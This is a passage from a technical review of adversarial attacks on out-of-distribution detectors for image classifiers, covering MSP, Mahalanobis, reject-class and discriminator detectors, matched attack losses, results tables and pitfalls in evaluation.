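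The outcome was different when the attacker didn't know which images were OOD and applied the same attack to all of them. One-step OOD→ID attacks raised the median score above the 99th percentile of the original scores, but the AUROC fell only slightly because ID and OOD scores rose together. The small drop in AUROC would help little if the defender used a fixed threshold. When only OOD images were perturbed, their median score also rose above the 99th percentile, so at least half of them would pass a threshold set to accept 95% of clean ID images. One-step ID→OOD attacks on all images changed the scores less but reduced the AUROC more, apparently because they lowered ID scores further than OOD scores.

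Enevoldsen and colleagues also tried using an image's response to an attack as a detection score, an idea related to ODIN's preprocessing. Their best version measured how much the maximum logit changed after a one-step ID→OOD attack. Its AUROC was 81%, slightly below the 83% of the maximum logit alone, and the two scores were strongly correlated.

Two of their results seem to contradict the rule that the attacker should follow the gradient of the score. When the attacker perturbed every image to raise its score, the log-MSP loss reduced the AUROC more than the maximum-logit loss did. The maximum-logit loss still raised the scores the most, consistent with the rule, but the AUROC depends on how the scores of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images move relative to each other.

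The other result is a real exception, because in the ID→OOD attack the 2-norm loss lowered the maximum logit further than the maximum-logit loss did. The gradient of the maximum logit gives the best direction only for a very small step, and it does not account for which class will have the largest logit after a large step. An evaluator who tests a maximum-logit detector with several losses should therefore include at least one that lowers several logits together.

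## Scores based on distance in feature space

MSP, energy and the maximum logit depend only on the logits. A distance score instead measures how far an image's features f(x), the outputs of an earlier layer of the network, lie from the features of the training images. To change this score, an attack has to move the image's features towards or away from those of the training images.

### The Mahalanobis score

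Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known distance score. They average the training features of each class c to get a class mean μ_c. They then compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, from the deviations of the training features from their own class means. The score is

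M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Without the minus sign, the expression is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image to class c, so M(x) is minus the squared distance to the nearest class. The factor Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to how much the features normally vary. If two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.01, a deviation of 1 in the first counts as much as a deviation of 0.1 in the second.

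If the features of each class followed a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, M would equal twice the log-density of the nearest class plus a constant. Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by showing that it gives class probabilities of the same form as a softmax. They prefer the distance because softmax confidence can be high for any input far from the decision boundary, even an abnormal one.

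The full detector computes a score M_ℓ at several layers ℓ and combines them as

s(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x) + b

A logistic regression trained to separate ID images from examples of abnormal ones sets the weights α_ℓ and the constant b. Like ODIN, the detector nudges the image to raise the score before computing the final score, but it does this separately for each layer. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, the FPR95 was 67.5% for MSP, 45.5% for M at the last feature layer alone, and 3.6% for the full detector. The 3.6% result required OOD images for tuning. When Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on attacked ID images instead, the FPR95 was 24.2%. The score is still used as a baseline, for example in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a paper on detecting attacked images.

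The gradient of the squared distance with respect to the features is 2Σ⁻¹(f(x) − μ_c), where c is the nearest class. In the example with variances 1 and 0.01, the two deviations contribute equally to the distance, but the gradient is 2 for the first feature and 20 for the second. An OOD→ID attack therefore focuses on features that vary little in the training data, to the extent that changes to the pixels can alter them.

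### Relative and nearest-neighbour distances

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background distance from the distance to each class. Let D_c be the squared distance to class c, and D₀ the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. The score is −min_c (D_c − D₀). An OOD→ID attack can raise this score by lowering the distance to a class, raising the background distance, or both.

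In Fort's tests, described earlier, the relative score was much more robust to attack than the ordinary one when the OOD images resembled the ID images. Its advantage was much smaller on the supposedly easier task with house numbers as OOD data, where its AUROC under attack was 43.22%, against 34.47% for the ordinary score. Both values are below 50%, which means both scores tended to rank OOD images as more in-distribution than ID images. Subtracting the background distance is therefore at best a partial defence.

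A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance r_k from the input to its k-th closest training image in feature space, rather than distances to class means. The score is −r_k. An attack on r_k moves the features towards that training image, and the gradient jumps whenever a different image becomes the k-th closest. Suppose there is one feature and the training values are 0, 1 and 5. An input at 5 has r₁ = 0, the most in-distribution score possible for k = 1, but r₂ = 4. For k = 2, an OOD→ID attack would move it left, away from the training value it matches. An attacker also needs the stored training features, or a similar collection, and must repeat the neighbour search as the image changes.

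Some distance-based scores use the cosine similarity between feature vectors, which depends only on their direction. An attack that only lengthens the feature vector does not change such a score.

### When the two attacks point in opposite directions

Raising MSP can increase the distance to the training data. Suppose a network has two features, a and b, and two equally common classes with means (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The shared covariance is the identity matrix, so the Mahalanobis distance equals the Euclidean distance. The logits are a and −a, so the MSP is 1/(1 + exp(−2|a|)).

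| Features | MSP | Squared distance | Relative squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.982 | 0 | −0.8 |
| (4, 0) | 0.9997 | 4 | 0.8 |
| (6, 0) | 0.99999 | 16 | 8.8 |

At (4, 0), an OOD→ID attack on MSP moves the point right, away from the class mean, while an attack on the distance score moves it in exactly the opposite direction, towards the mean.

Softmax probabilities depend on how well the features fit each class relative to the others. At (4, 0) the squared distances to the two means are 4 and 36, and at (6, 0) they are 16 and 64. The gap grows from 32 to 48, so the first class gets a higher softmax probability at (6, 0), even though that point is farther from both means.

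If the features are Gaussian, about 95% of ID inputs have a squared distance below 5.99, so that value is a natural threshold. The detector flags an OOD input at (5, 0), whose squared distance is 9. Moving the input to (6, 0) raises its MSP but makes it easier to flag, while moving it to (4, 0) gets it accepted.

The ID→OOD attacks also conflict. Starting from (4, 0), an attack that lowers MSP moves left through (2, 0), where the distance is zero, and ends at (0, 0), where MSP is 0.5, the lowest possible value with two classes. The squared distance there is 4, so the Mahalanobis detector still accepts the input even though MSP is at its minimum. An attack on the distance would instead move right or change b, and changing b has no effect on MSP.

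Whether the attacks conflict depends on the starting point. At (1, 0), both OOD→ID attacks move the point right, and their directions differ only after it passes the class mean. An evaluator who reuses an MSP attack against a distance detector might therefore find that it works on some images but moves the distance score in the wrong direction on others.

The relative column uses a background variance of 5 for a, because the class means add 4 to the variance of 1 within each class. The background variance of b is 1, the same as within the classes, so b cancels out of the relative distance. The features (2, 10) have a squared distance of 100 but a relative squared distance of −0.8, the same as at the class mean. An attack on the relative score would not change b, and the ordinary Mahalanobis detector would still flag the result. For inputs with b = 0, the relative distance is smallest at a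 = 2.5, slightly beyond the class mean.

A cosine-based neighbour score would be the same for all three rows of the table, because their feature vectors point in the same direction.

### Published attacks and the meaning of the label

In the ALOE paper, Chen and colleagues attack the Mahalanobis detector through the output of its logistic regression,

p = 1/(1 + exp(−s(x)))

According to the paper, the regression predicts 1 for ID images and 0 for OOD images, so p is the estimated probability that the image is ID. The attack runs ten steps of standard PGD to increase the loss. At each step it computes M_ℓ at every layer for the perturbed image, then s and p. The loss is −log p if the original image is ID, or −log(1 − p) if it is OOD.

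For an ID image with p = 0.9, the loss −log p is 0.105. An ID→OOD attack that increases this loss to 2.303 lowers p to 0.1. For an OOD image with p = 0.1, the loss is −log(1 − p), and an OOD→ID attack that increases it from 0.105 to 2.303 raises p to 0.9.

The derivatives of the two losses with respect to s are −(1 − p), which is always negative, and p, which is always positive. In exact arithmetic, the attack therefore takes the same steps as one that lowers or raises s directly. Using s directly also avoids the rounding problem that affects log-MSP. In 32-bit arithmetic, computing the loss from p makes the gradient vanish for an ID image at s = 20 and for an OOD image at s = −100.

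The algorithm leaves out the per-layer nudges but still reduced the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 32.54%. A matched attack would have to nudge the image separately for each layer, compute the gradient of M_ℓ at that image, and sum the gradients with weights α_ℓ. With L layers, this takes about 2L gradient computations per step, unless some can share work. Even the published evaluation was slow. Chen and colleagues estimated 20 hours for Mahalanobis and four hours for each of the other detectors in the ATOM experiments.

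The ATOM attack applies only to OOD images and increases −log p, the loss that ALOE uses for *ID* images. If ATOM used ALOE's labels, this would lower the score of an OOD image and make it easier to detect. The ATOM paper doesn't state which label its regression predicts as 1. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, however, the attack reduced the AUROC from 90.30% to 12.47% and raised the share of OOD images accepted from 26.95% to 95.07%. An attack in the wrong direction would have improved both figures, so the regression almost certainly predicts 1 for OOD, unless the code differs from the printed formula.

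| | ALOE | ATOM |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of p | probability of ID | probability of OOD (inferred) |
| Loss increased for an OOD image | −log(1 − p) | −log p |
| Effect on p | rises | falls |
| Effect on the detector | accepts more OOD images | accepts more OOD images |

The two training sets also differ. In ATOM, Chen and colleagues trained the regression to separate clean ID images from attacked versions of the same images. This training did not protect the detector from an attack on its own score. An evaluator given such a regression can find out how it labels the two classes by computing p for a few clean ID images.

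Other papers are also inconsistent about the sign of the score. Fort calls the smallest distance an uncertainty score but writes it with a minus sign, which makes it higher for ID images. The figures use the opposite sign. In one, an attack lowers the score of an OOD image of an aeroplane from about 2,800 to about 600, where a lower score means more in-distribution. *Provable Adversarial Detection* calls the minimum distance a confidence score, although a larger distance should mean less confidence.

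Lee and colleagues tested an attack on their own detector in 2018. They generated images by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class, at the last feature layer and then at every block of the network. The images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. The Mahalanobis detector still separated them from real photographs better than the other detectors did, and Lee and colleagues concluded that it was robust.

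The later attacks contradict that conclusion, and there are several possible reasons why this one failed. The version that used only the last layer ignored the rest of the detector, and even the version that used every block may not have accounted for the nudges. The attack may also have reduced the distance too far. With 512 Gaussian features, the squared distance from an image to its own class mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32, so an image very close to the mean is highly unusual. M would score that image as perfectly in-distribution, but a logistic regression can give some layers negative weights and flag images that are too close. An attacker facing a learned combination should optimise s rather than each distance separately.

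*An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (2020) attributes the weakness to the way the detector reduces each feature map to its average. Each layer produces maps that record where in the image a pattern occurs, and averaging discards the location. For example, two-by-two maps with values (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) have the same average, so the detector gets the same value from both. The attacker only has to match the averages, which very different images can share.

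### Adding a distance penalty

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) measured how quickly a distance detector fails once the attacker's loss includes the distance. The perturbation has a minimum size instead of the usual maximum, and the classifier has to keep predicting the original, correct label. Each step lowers the classification loss, and a projection pushes the image back out if it comes too close to the original.

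In the main comparison, the perturbation to a CIFAR-10 image had a Euclidean length of about 12, whereas a budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74. When the minimum length was 12, five volunteers named the right class in about 9% of trials, so it is reasonable to treat these images as OOD even though they started as ID photographs. The experiment therefore resembles an OOD→ID attack, but it allows much larger perturbations than the small-budget attacks above.

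When the attack ignored the distance, a Mahalanobis detector flagged 100% of the images and MSP flagged none. Borji then changed the loss to

classification loss + λ · (Mahalanobis distance)

and varied λ. The thresholds came from separate clean images and rejected 5% of them.

| λ | Original label kept (%) | Flagged by Mahalanobis (%) | Flagged by MSP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
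| 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.03 | 97 | 0 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 77 | 0 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 1 |

The smallest penalty defeated the Mahalanobis detector completely without making the attack worse at preserving the label or evading MSP. With larger penalties, MSP flagged up to 34% of images, and the classifier kept the original label less often. At λ = 1, the classifier kept the original label about as often as expected by chance with ten classes, and MSP again flagged almost nothing. A plausible explanation is that the strongest penalties pulled the features close to the mean of another class, where the classifier was confident in the wrong label.

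A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to different images, failed in the same way. Lee and colleagues had argued that access to the class means and covariance is a strong assumption, because computing them requires information about the training data. Borji's result suggests that an attacker can estimate them from other images of the same kind. The attacker still needs the network, because the attack computes gradients through its features.

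The result also held for a classifier trained to resist small perturbations. At λ = 0.001, the attack kept every label and reduced Mahalanobis detection from 100% to 0%. On a small vision transformer, the detector flagged only 43% of the images without a penalty, and the same λ reduced this to 0%.

A detector with a separate covariance for each class was not robust to the penalty once its threshold was set properly. With the original threshold, it flagged 100% of the images at every λ, but it also rejected 77% of new clean images because the threshold had been set on the same images used to estimate the covariances.

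Borji also tested a cosine-based nearest-neighbour detector, which flagged none of the images even without a penalty, because their features had kept a high cosine similarity to the training features. This matches the two-feature example, where moving from (2, 0) to (6, 0) changes the vector's length but not its direction. The result gives little evidence about how hard a nearest-neighbour score is to attack, since this attack never needed to target it.

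### Attacking two scores at once

A defender might combine MSP with a distance score and accept an image only if it passes both thresholds. In the two-feature example, suppose the MSP must be at least 0.95 and the squared distance at most 5.99. With b = 0, the detector accepts positive values of a from about 1.47 to 4.45. The two scores have opposite gradients over much of this range, but an OOD→ID attack only has to reach the range, not maximise either score.

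Minimising the weighted loss −log MSP + λ · (squared distance) with λ = 0.001 finds such a point at a = 3.32, where the MSP is 0.9987 and the squared distance is 1.73. This small weight is enough because log-MSP is almost flat once the output is peaked, while the distance keeps growing. The same effect may explain why λ = 0.001 was enough in Borji's experiment, where the classifier was already almost certain of the label. Mahalanobis distances can also be in the thousands, so the penalty can be large even when λ is small.

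The weight still needs tuning when the scores have different scales. An alternative is to minimise

max(0, τ₁ − S₁) + λ · max(0, τ₂ − S₂)

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two thresholds. Each term becomes zero when its score passes, so the attack works only on the score that still fails. If the threshold is unknown, or the evaluator wants an AUROC, the weighted sum is more useful because it keeps improving both scores.

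An attack on one distance score may not work against another. When Borji penalised only the distance at the last feature layer, a Mahalanobis detector at an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the images. Adding the earlier layer to the loss reduced this to 0% without changing any of the classifier's labels. The attacker needed to know which layers to include, but including them had no measurable drawback.

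That isn't always true. On the vision transformer, the share of labels kept fell to 93% at λ = 0.01 and 66% at λ = 0.02, so the attacker had less room to choose λ. In Kalita and Singh's consistency-score test, described earlier, the larger penalty left almost no successful attacks on the classifier.

*ODDR* (2023) reports a similar trade-off for adversarial patches, small regions of an image that an attacker can fill with any content to fool a classifier or an object detector. The defence cuts the image into fragments and looks for those with an unusually large Mahalanobis distance from the rest. When the attack forced the patch to resemble clean fragments, the separate peak of large distances disappeared, but the patch no longer reduced accuracy. A better optimiser might have achieved both, and the developers of the defence ran the test themselves. Still, a patch can change only a small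 region, whereas Borji's attack could change every pixel by a large amount. How much harder a second score makes the attack probably depends on how much freedom the first one leaves, and none of these experiments measures that for MSP and Mahalanobis distance together within a budget such as 8/255.

Combining the two scores makes an ID→OOD attack easier, because the image has to fail only one of the two tests. The attacker can run a separate attack on each score and keep whichever succeeds. The combination can also reject more unmodified ID images, since two thresholds that each reject 5% of ID inputs can together reject up to 10%.

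## Detectors with a reject class or a separate discriminator

MSP, energy and the distance scores detect OOD inputs using a network trained to tell the known classes apart. Other detectors are trained on ID images and outliers to make the OOD decision directly, and have an output for it. An attack on such a detector has to change that output. Making the softmax output more peaked may not change it, and can even move it in the wrong direction.

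### What each detector learns

ATOM adds a reject class to the K known classes and computes the softmax over all K + 1. The detector flags an image as out-of-distribution when the reject class's probability r reaches a threshold, so the detection score is 1 − r. An image that passes is labeled with the most probable known class.

Training combines the usual classification loss on ID images with −log r on outliers. For half of each batch, PGD first perturbs the images to lower r. Chen and colleagues found that r soon approached 1 for most random outliers, which left the network little to learn from them. Before each epoch, they therefore draw 400,000 candidates from a large collection of small web images, sort them by r, and train on 100,000 with fairly low values. They skip the lowest eighth for CIFAR-10 and the lowest half for CIFAR-100.

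ROWL, as Chen and colleagues call it, is a classifier that Sehwag and colleagues proposed in 2019. It also has a single reject class, and it is trained on attacked versions of both ID images and outliers. It labels an image OOD if the reject class is the most probable, with no adjustable threshold.

SOFL, from *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020), has five reject classes for CIFAR-10 and ten for CIFAR-100. The outliers have no labels, so the training procedure assigns each one a reject class. It uses the network's top class if that is a reject class, and otherwise picks a reject class at random. An outlier that looks like ID data can therefore get a different label each time, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* says helps separate ID images hidden among the outliers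 from real outliers. Here r is the sum of the reject classes' probabilities, and the score is again 1 − r. SOFL doesn't train on attacked images.

ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator) keeps the classifier's classes unchanged and adds a second network, the discriminator D. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues train the classifier to resist attacks and pass its features f(x) to D. The output D(f(x)) lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means ID, and serves directly as a detection score.

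### The matched losses

The attacker increases the loss in each case.

| Detector | Detection score | OOD→ID loss | ID→OOD loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 1 − r | −log r | log r |
| ROWL | 1 if a known class leads, otherwise 0 | −log r | none published |
| SOFL | 1 − r, with r summed over the reject classes | −log r | none published |
| ATD | D(f(x)) | −log(1 − D(f(x))) | −log D(f(x)) |

Chen and colleagues give the OOD→ID losses for ATOM, ROWL and SOFL, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues give both the OOD→ID and ID→OOD losses for ATOM and ATD. Negating the OOD→ID losses would give the missing ID→OOD loss for SOFL and a usable one for ROWL. The ATD losses have the same form as ALOE's losses for the Mahalanobis detector, because both detectors output an estimated probability that the input is ID.

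The log-odds of rejection show which logits the attack moves:

log( r / (1 − r) ) = z_reject − log Σ_known exp(zₖ)

The last term is the LSE of the known classes. An OOD→ID attack on ATOM is therefore like an attack on the energy score, except that it also pushes the reject logit down. As with MSP, using the log-odds as the loss would avoid rounding errors when the output saturates, which here happens when r is close to 1. Neither appendix uses the log-odds loss.

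With several reject classes, the attacker has to lower the sum of their probabilities. Suppose SOFL had two known classes followed by two reject classes, with probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2), so that r = 0.8. Applying ATOM's loss to the third class alone would give the logit gradient (0.1, 0.1, −0.4, 0.2), which raises the other reject class's logit faster than either known class's. Even if the attack reduced the third class's probability to zero and left the other logits unchanged, r would still be 0.5. The gradient of the matched loss is (0.1, 0.1, −0.15, −0.05), which lowers both reject logits.

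### When the MSP attack backfires

Suppose a classifier has two known classes and one reject class, and an OOD image gives the probabilities (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). With a threshold of 0.5 on the reject probability r, the detector flags the image as OOD. An evaluator then reuses the OOD→ID attack for MSP, which lowers the entropy. The code runs without error because entropy is defined for any number of classes.

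| Loss the attacker increases | Gradient with respect to the logits |
|---|---|
| minus entropy | (−0.132, −0.132, 0.264) |
| cross-entropy to uniform | (−0.133, −0.133, 0.267) |
| log-MSP | (−0.2, −0.2, 0.4) |
| −log r, matched | (0.2, 0.2, −0.4) |

All three MSP losses raise the reject logit and lower the other two. The matched loss points in exactly the opposite direction. If each attack manages to change the reject logit by 1 and leaves the known logits where they were, the results are:

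| | Each known class | Reject class | Entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.950 | flagged |
| after lowering the entropy | 0.098 | 0.803 | 0.633 | flagged |
| after lowering r | 0.322 | 0.356 | 1.097 | accepted |

The mismatched attack makes the image easier to detect. The successful attack leaves the output almost uniform, which an MSP detector would treat as a strong sign of an OOD input.

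Entropy would also be low if one known class took nearly all the probability, and the image would then pass the detector. But the attack starts with the reject class leading, and the gradient strengthens the leading class. If a known class leads clearly, as in (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), lowering the entropy pushes the reject logit down. The MSP attack therefore tends to help on images that are already close to passing and to fail on those that the detector rejects firmly. Leaving the reject class out of the entropy doesn't fix this. If the two known classes are equally likely, each has probability 0.5 after rescaling, and the entropy has no gradient at that point.

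The MSP version of the ID→OOD attack fails less severely. It flattens the output, and a flat output over ten known classes and one reject class has r = 1/11, or about 0.09, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still accept the image. The matched attack instead pushes r toward 1.

ATOM's detection score doesn't depend on which known class gains probability when r falls. The outputs (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), where the last entry is r, both score 0.7. An attacker who also wants a particular label can use the targeted loss described earlier, because r can't exceed 1 minus the probability of the target class.

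Sehwag and colleagues tested their own defence with this targeted attack. With ImageNet photographs and a budget of 8/255, adding a reject class and 5,000 ImageNet training images reduced the share of images that reached their target class from 44.9% to 7.4%. The share that evaded the detector could be higher than 7.4%, because an image aimed at "cat" but classified as "dog" evaded the detector but counted as a failed attack.

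### ROWL's yes-or-no score

ROWL's score is 0 when the reject class has the highest probability and 1 otherwise. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump between the two values, where it is undefined, so PGD on the score would never change a pixel. The attacker has to use the probabilities behind the decision instead, so Chen and colleagues attack ROWL with −log r.

This surrogate loss does not perfectly match ROWL's decision, which also depends on how the known classes share their probability. For example, ROWL accepts (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) but rejects (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), although r is 0.4 in both cases. The largest known logit minus the reject logit would match the decision more closely, because it becomes positive exactly when ROWL starts to accept the image. The results below show that −log r was still strong enough.

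The binary score also makes AUROC much less informative. Most pairs of images now tie, and a tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC reduces to

AUROC = 1 − (share of OOD images accepted + share of ID images rejected) / 2

On CIFAR-10, ROWL rejects 1.04% of ID images. If an OOD→ID attack gets every OOD image accepted, the AUROC is 1 − (1 + 0.0104)/2, or 49.48%. It can't go lower unless the attacker also perturbs ID images. A continuous score can fall to 0% under the same attack, because attacked OOD images can score higher than the ID images instead of tying with them. An AUROC near 50% therefore means that ROWL failed completely, and doesn't show that it held up better than a detector at 14%. Using 1 − r as ROWL's score would make the comparison fair, but Chen and colleagues kept the binary version.

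### ATOM's results under attack

Chen and colleagues attacked only the OOD images, with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps of 1/255. They used a different loss for each detector, given in the same appendix. The table gives percentages averaged over six OOD sets. "OOD accepted" is the FPR95 except for ROWL, where it is the rate under a fixed rule that accepts about 99% of ID images.

| Training data | Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | OOD accepted, no attack | OOD accepted, attack |
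|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 91.79 | 13.82 | 50.54 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SOFL | 99.04 | 1.01 | 2.78 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROWL | 86.96 | 49.49 | 25.03 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 99.20 | 88.94 | 1.69 | 20.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 76.11 | 2.25 | 78.05 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | SOFL | 91.21 | 0.35 | 43.36 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ROWL | 53.02 | 49.69 | 93.35 | 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 93.06 | 88.03 | 32.30 | 38.72 |

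A reject class alone does not protect a detector from attack. SOFL was almost as good as ATOM on unmodified CIFAR-10 images but failed completely under attack. When Chen and colleagues kept ATOM's reject class and its selection of outliers but left out the attacked training images, the FPR95 under attack was 79.35 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10.

ROWL's failure is harder to explain because its training did include attacked outliers. But it used far fewer of them, 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 500 for CIFAR-100, to keep the reject class about the same size as the others. With 500 outliers, it accepted 93.35% of OOD images even without an attack, so an attack could raise that rate by at most 6.65 percentage points. The shortage of outliers is a plausible reason for the failure, but ROWL and ATOM differ in other ways, including the attacks on ID images in ROWL's training.

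ATOM's results vary widely between OOD sets, which its averages don't show. For the CIFAR-10 network, 0.38% of attacked images passed when the OOD data were small crops from a collection of scene photographs. When Chen and colleagues shrank whole photographs from the same collection instead, 52.76% passed. The average AUROC and FPR95 on CIFAR-10 imply that an ID image outscores an OOD image that passes only about 46% to 66% of the time, so most of the OOD images that pass can't be scoring just above the threshold.

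A stronger attack than the 40-step one, with 100 steps and five random restarts, raised the share of OOD images that ATOM accepted from 20.55% to 26.88% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.72% to 45.11% on CIFAR-100, and lowered the AUROCs to 83.78% and 82.32%. ATOM still did far better than the other three detectors did against the 40-step attack. But its training attacks use the same loss and budget as these tests, and they never perturb ID images, which leaves the detector open to ID→OOD attacks.

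### Attacking ATD through its features

In ATD, a generator network supplies part of the OOD training data. It produces artificial feature vectors, not images, and tries to make the discriminator accept them. The discriminator maximises

average over ID images of log D(f(x*)) + α · average over outliers of log(1 − D(f(x*))) + (1 − α) · average over generated features g of log(1 − D(g))

with α = 0.5. Here x* is an attacked image. For ID images the training attack lowers D, and for outliers it raises D, so the discriminator trains against the same two kinds of attack that the matched losses produce. The generated features need no separate attack, on Azizmalayeri and colleagues' account, because the generator is already trying to fool the discriminator.

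The attacker has to differentiate through both networks, from D back through f to the pixels. The score doesn't use the classifier's logits, so an attack that only sharpens or flattens the softmax output changes the score only by accident, if at all. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried a similar attack, an ordinary one on the predicted label, and it lowered ATD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 91.8%. A matched attack on the ID images lowered it to 83.7%.

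The AUROC was 86.2% against a matched attack on OOD images only, with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. This can't be compared directly with ATOM's 88.94% because the OOD images come from a different selection of eight datasets.

Much of this resistance comes from the robust features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues used features from an ordinary classifier but still trained the discriminator on attacked images, the AUROC under the OOD→ID attack fell to 14.7%. It was 72.0% with robust features and a discriminator trained without attacked images. The discriminator receives only the features, so it can hardly correct for them when small pixel changes have moved them a long way.

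## Telling a robust detector from a weak attack

An AUROC measured under attack is an upper bound on the AUROC under the best attack within the same budget. ATD's 86.2% was measured under 100 steps of PGD, and a better attack could push it lower. A high figure may come from a robust detector or a weak attack, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which.

### An attack on the wrong score

Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared seven scores on one HALO classifier, which they had trained to resist attacks on ID and OOD images. They tested every score against the same softmax attack, which raises or lowers the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution within a budget of 8/255. Of the seven scores, OpenMax extends the softmax with an estimated probability that the input belongs to an unknown class, and SHE uses the energy function of a simplified Hopfield network, a model of associative memory.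 The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged over six OOD sets with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

| Score | No attack | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relative Mahalanobis | 83.23 | 69.65 | 74.39 | 59.61 |
| SHE | 85.79 | 74.49 | 74.98 | 60.80 |
| MSP | 89.87 | 76.80 | 78.52 | 61.82 |
| ODIN | 90.54 | 77.72 | 79.17 | 62.42 |
| OpenMax | 90.64 | 77.97 | 79.48 | 62.49 |
| energy | 91.12 | 78.17 | 79.96 | 62.66 |
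| GEN | 91.13 | 78.17 | 79.96 | 62.66 |

Lyons Keenan and colleagues say that this attack works for MSP, GEN and ODIN, but may overestimate the robustness of scores that don't depend on how uniform the softmax output is, such as relative Mahalanobis. They didn't run a matched attack on relative Mahalanobis because the softmax attack had already lowered its AUROC considerably. That is a fair reason if the aim is to show that the score is vulnerable. Relative Mahalanobis would also still rank last under a matched attack, since a stronger attack could only lower its AUROC further.

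The ranking at the top of the table is less certain. Energy, SHE and OpenMax are not on the list of scores that the attack suits, and energy ties with GEN to two decimal places in every attacked column. With both groups attacked, the five best scores lie within 0.84 points of each other, and an attack on LSE could easily worsen energy's result by more than that.

A matched attack might also lower the figure for relative Mahalanobis by a lot. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran PGD end to end through each detector they tested, also at 8/255 with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The next table compares their results for five defended classifiers with HALO's. Both ID and OOD images were attacked. AT is ordinary adversarial training on ID images, and HAT is a variant that loses less accuracy on unmodified images. OSAD adds denoising layers and learns to reconstruct the clean image. AOE adds unmodified outliers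 to adversarial training, and ALOE adds attacked ones.

| Classifier | MSP, no attack | MSP, attack | Relative Mahalanobis, no attack | Relative Mahalanobis, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 73.5 | 17.4 | 83.6 | 15.1 |
| HAT | 77.0 | 32.5 | 87.8 | 25.8 |
| OSAD | 69.8 | 15.4 | 77.6 | 12.3 |
| AOE | 78.0 | 28.5 | 78.0 | 7.5 |
| ALOE | 84.3 | 28.7 | 81.5 | 2.2 |
| HALO, softmax attack | 89.87 | 61.82 | 83.23 | 59.61 |

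Relative Mahalanobis lost 11 to 24 points more than MSP on the first five classifiers, but about four points less on HALO. A mismatched attack would produce this reversal, but so might the differences in classifiers and OOD sets, so this isn't proof.

### Attacks that aim only at the classifier

An evaluator can also attack the predicted label and then measure how well the detector works, as the original tests of OSAD did. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked OSAD's predicted labels on ID images, its AUROC with the OpenMax score fell only from 82.7% to 81.3%. When they attacked the score on the same images, AUROC fell to 54.4%. Accuracy fell further under the label attack, to 41.9%, than under the score attack, which left it at 77.7%.

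Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, examine 16 detectors that can be added to a trained classifier without retraining it. They distinguish attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector, and study the former. They also propose a roadmap of increasingly demanding tests. The first level, which they want every new detector to face, uses standard classifier attacks on shared datasets. The last level is defence against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the detector in mind. They include it for completeness and don't consider it the ultimate goal for OOD detectors.

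Researchers disagree about what a detector is for. Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a photograph of a cat as a dog. Lorenz and colleagues want the detector to flag the image, because the label is wrong. In an ID→OOD evaluation, the same flag is an error, because the image still shows a cat. The same behaviour can therefore score well in one evaluation and badly in the other, so "adversarially robust" means little unless the evaluator specifies which outcome counts as correct.

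In their overview of the 16 detectors, Lorenz and colleagues mark only the two Mahalanobis scores as partly robust. An attack on the label isn't designed to keep an image's features close to those of the training images, so a distance score may well catch it. This protection disappears once the attacker also targets distance, as Borji showed with the smallest penalty.

*TriScore* (October 2026) acknowledges the same limitation. Its main comparison covers four ImageNet classifiers and ten attacks, which the paper states are not adaptive. The combined detector had the best mean AUROC among 15 baselines on all four classifiers and the best mean FPR95 on three. Across the 40 combinations of attack and classifier, it had the best AUROC in 27 and the best FPR95 in 19.

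All ten attacks try to change the label. They differ in how they search for the perturbation, so a detector that does well against all of them has still not faced an attacker who wants to change its score. In the test described earlier, where the attack took TriScore's detector into account, between 85% and 99% of attacked images got past it. The non-adaptive results are useful for rejecting detectors that fail even against an attacker who ignores them, and several strong baselines came close to random guessing on at least one classifier.

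### Flat regions

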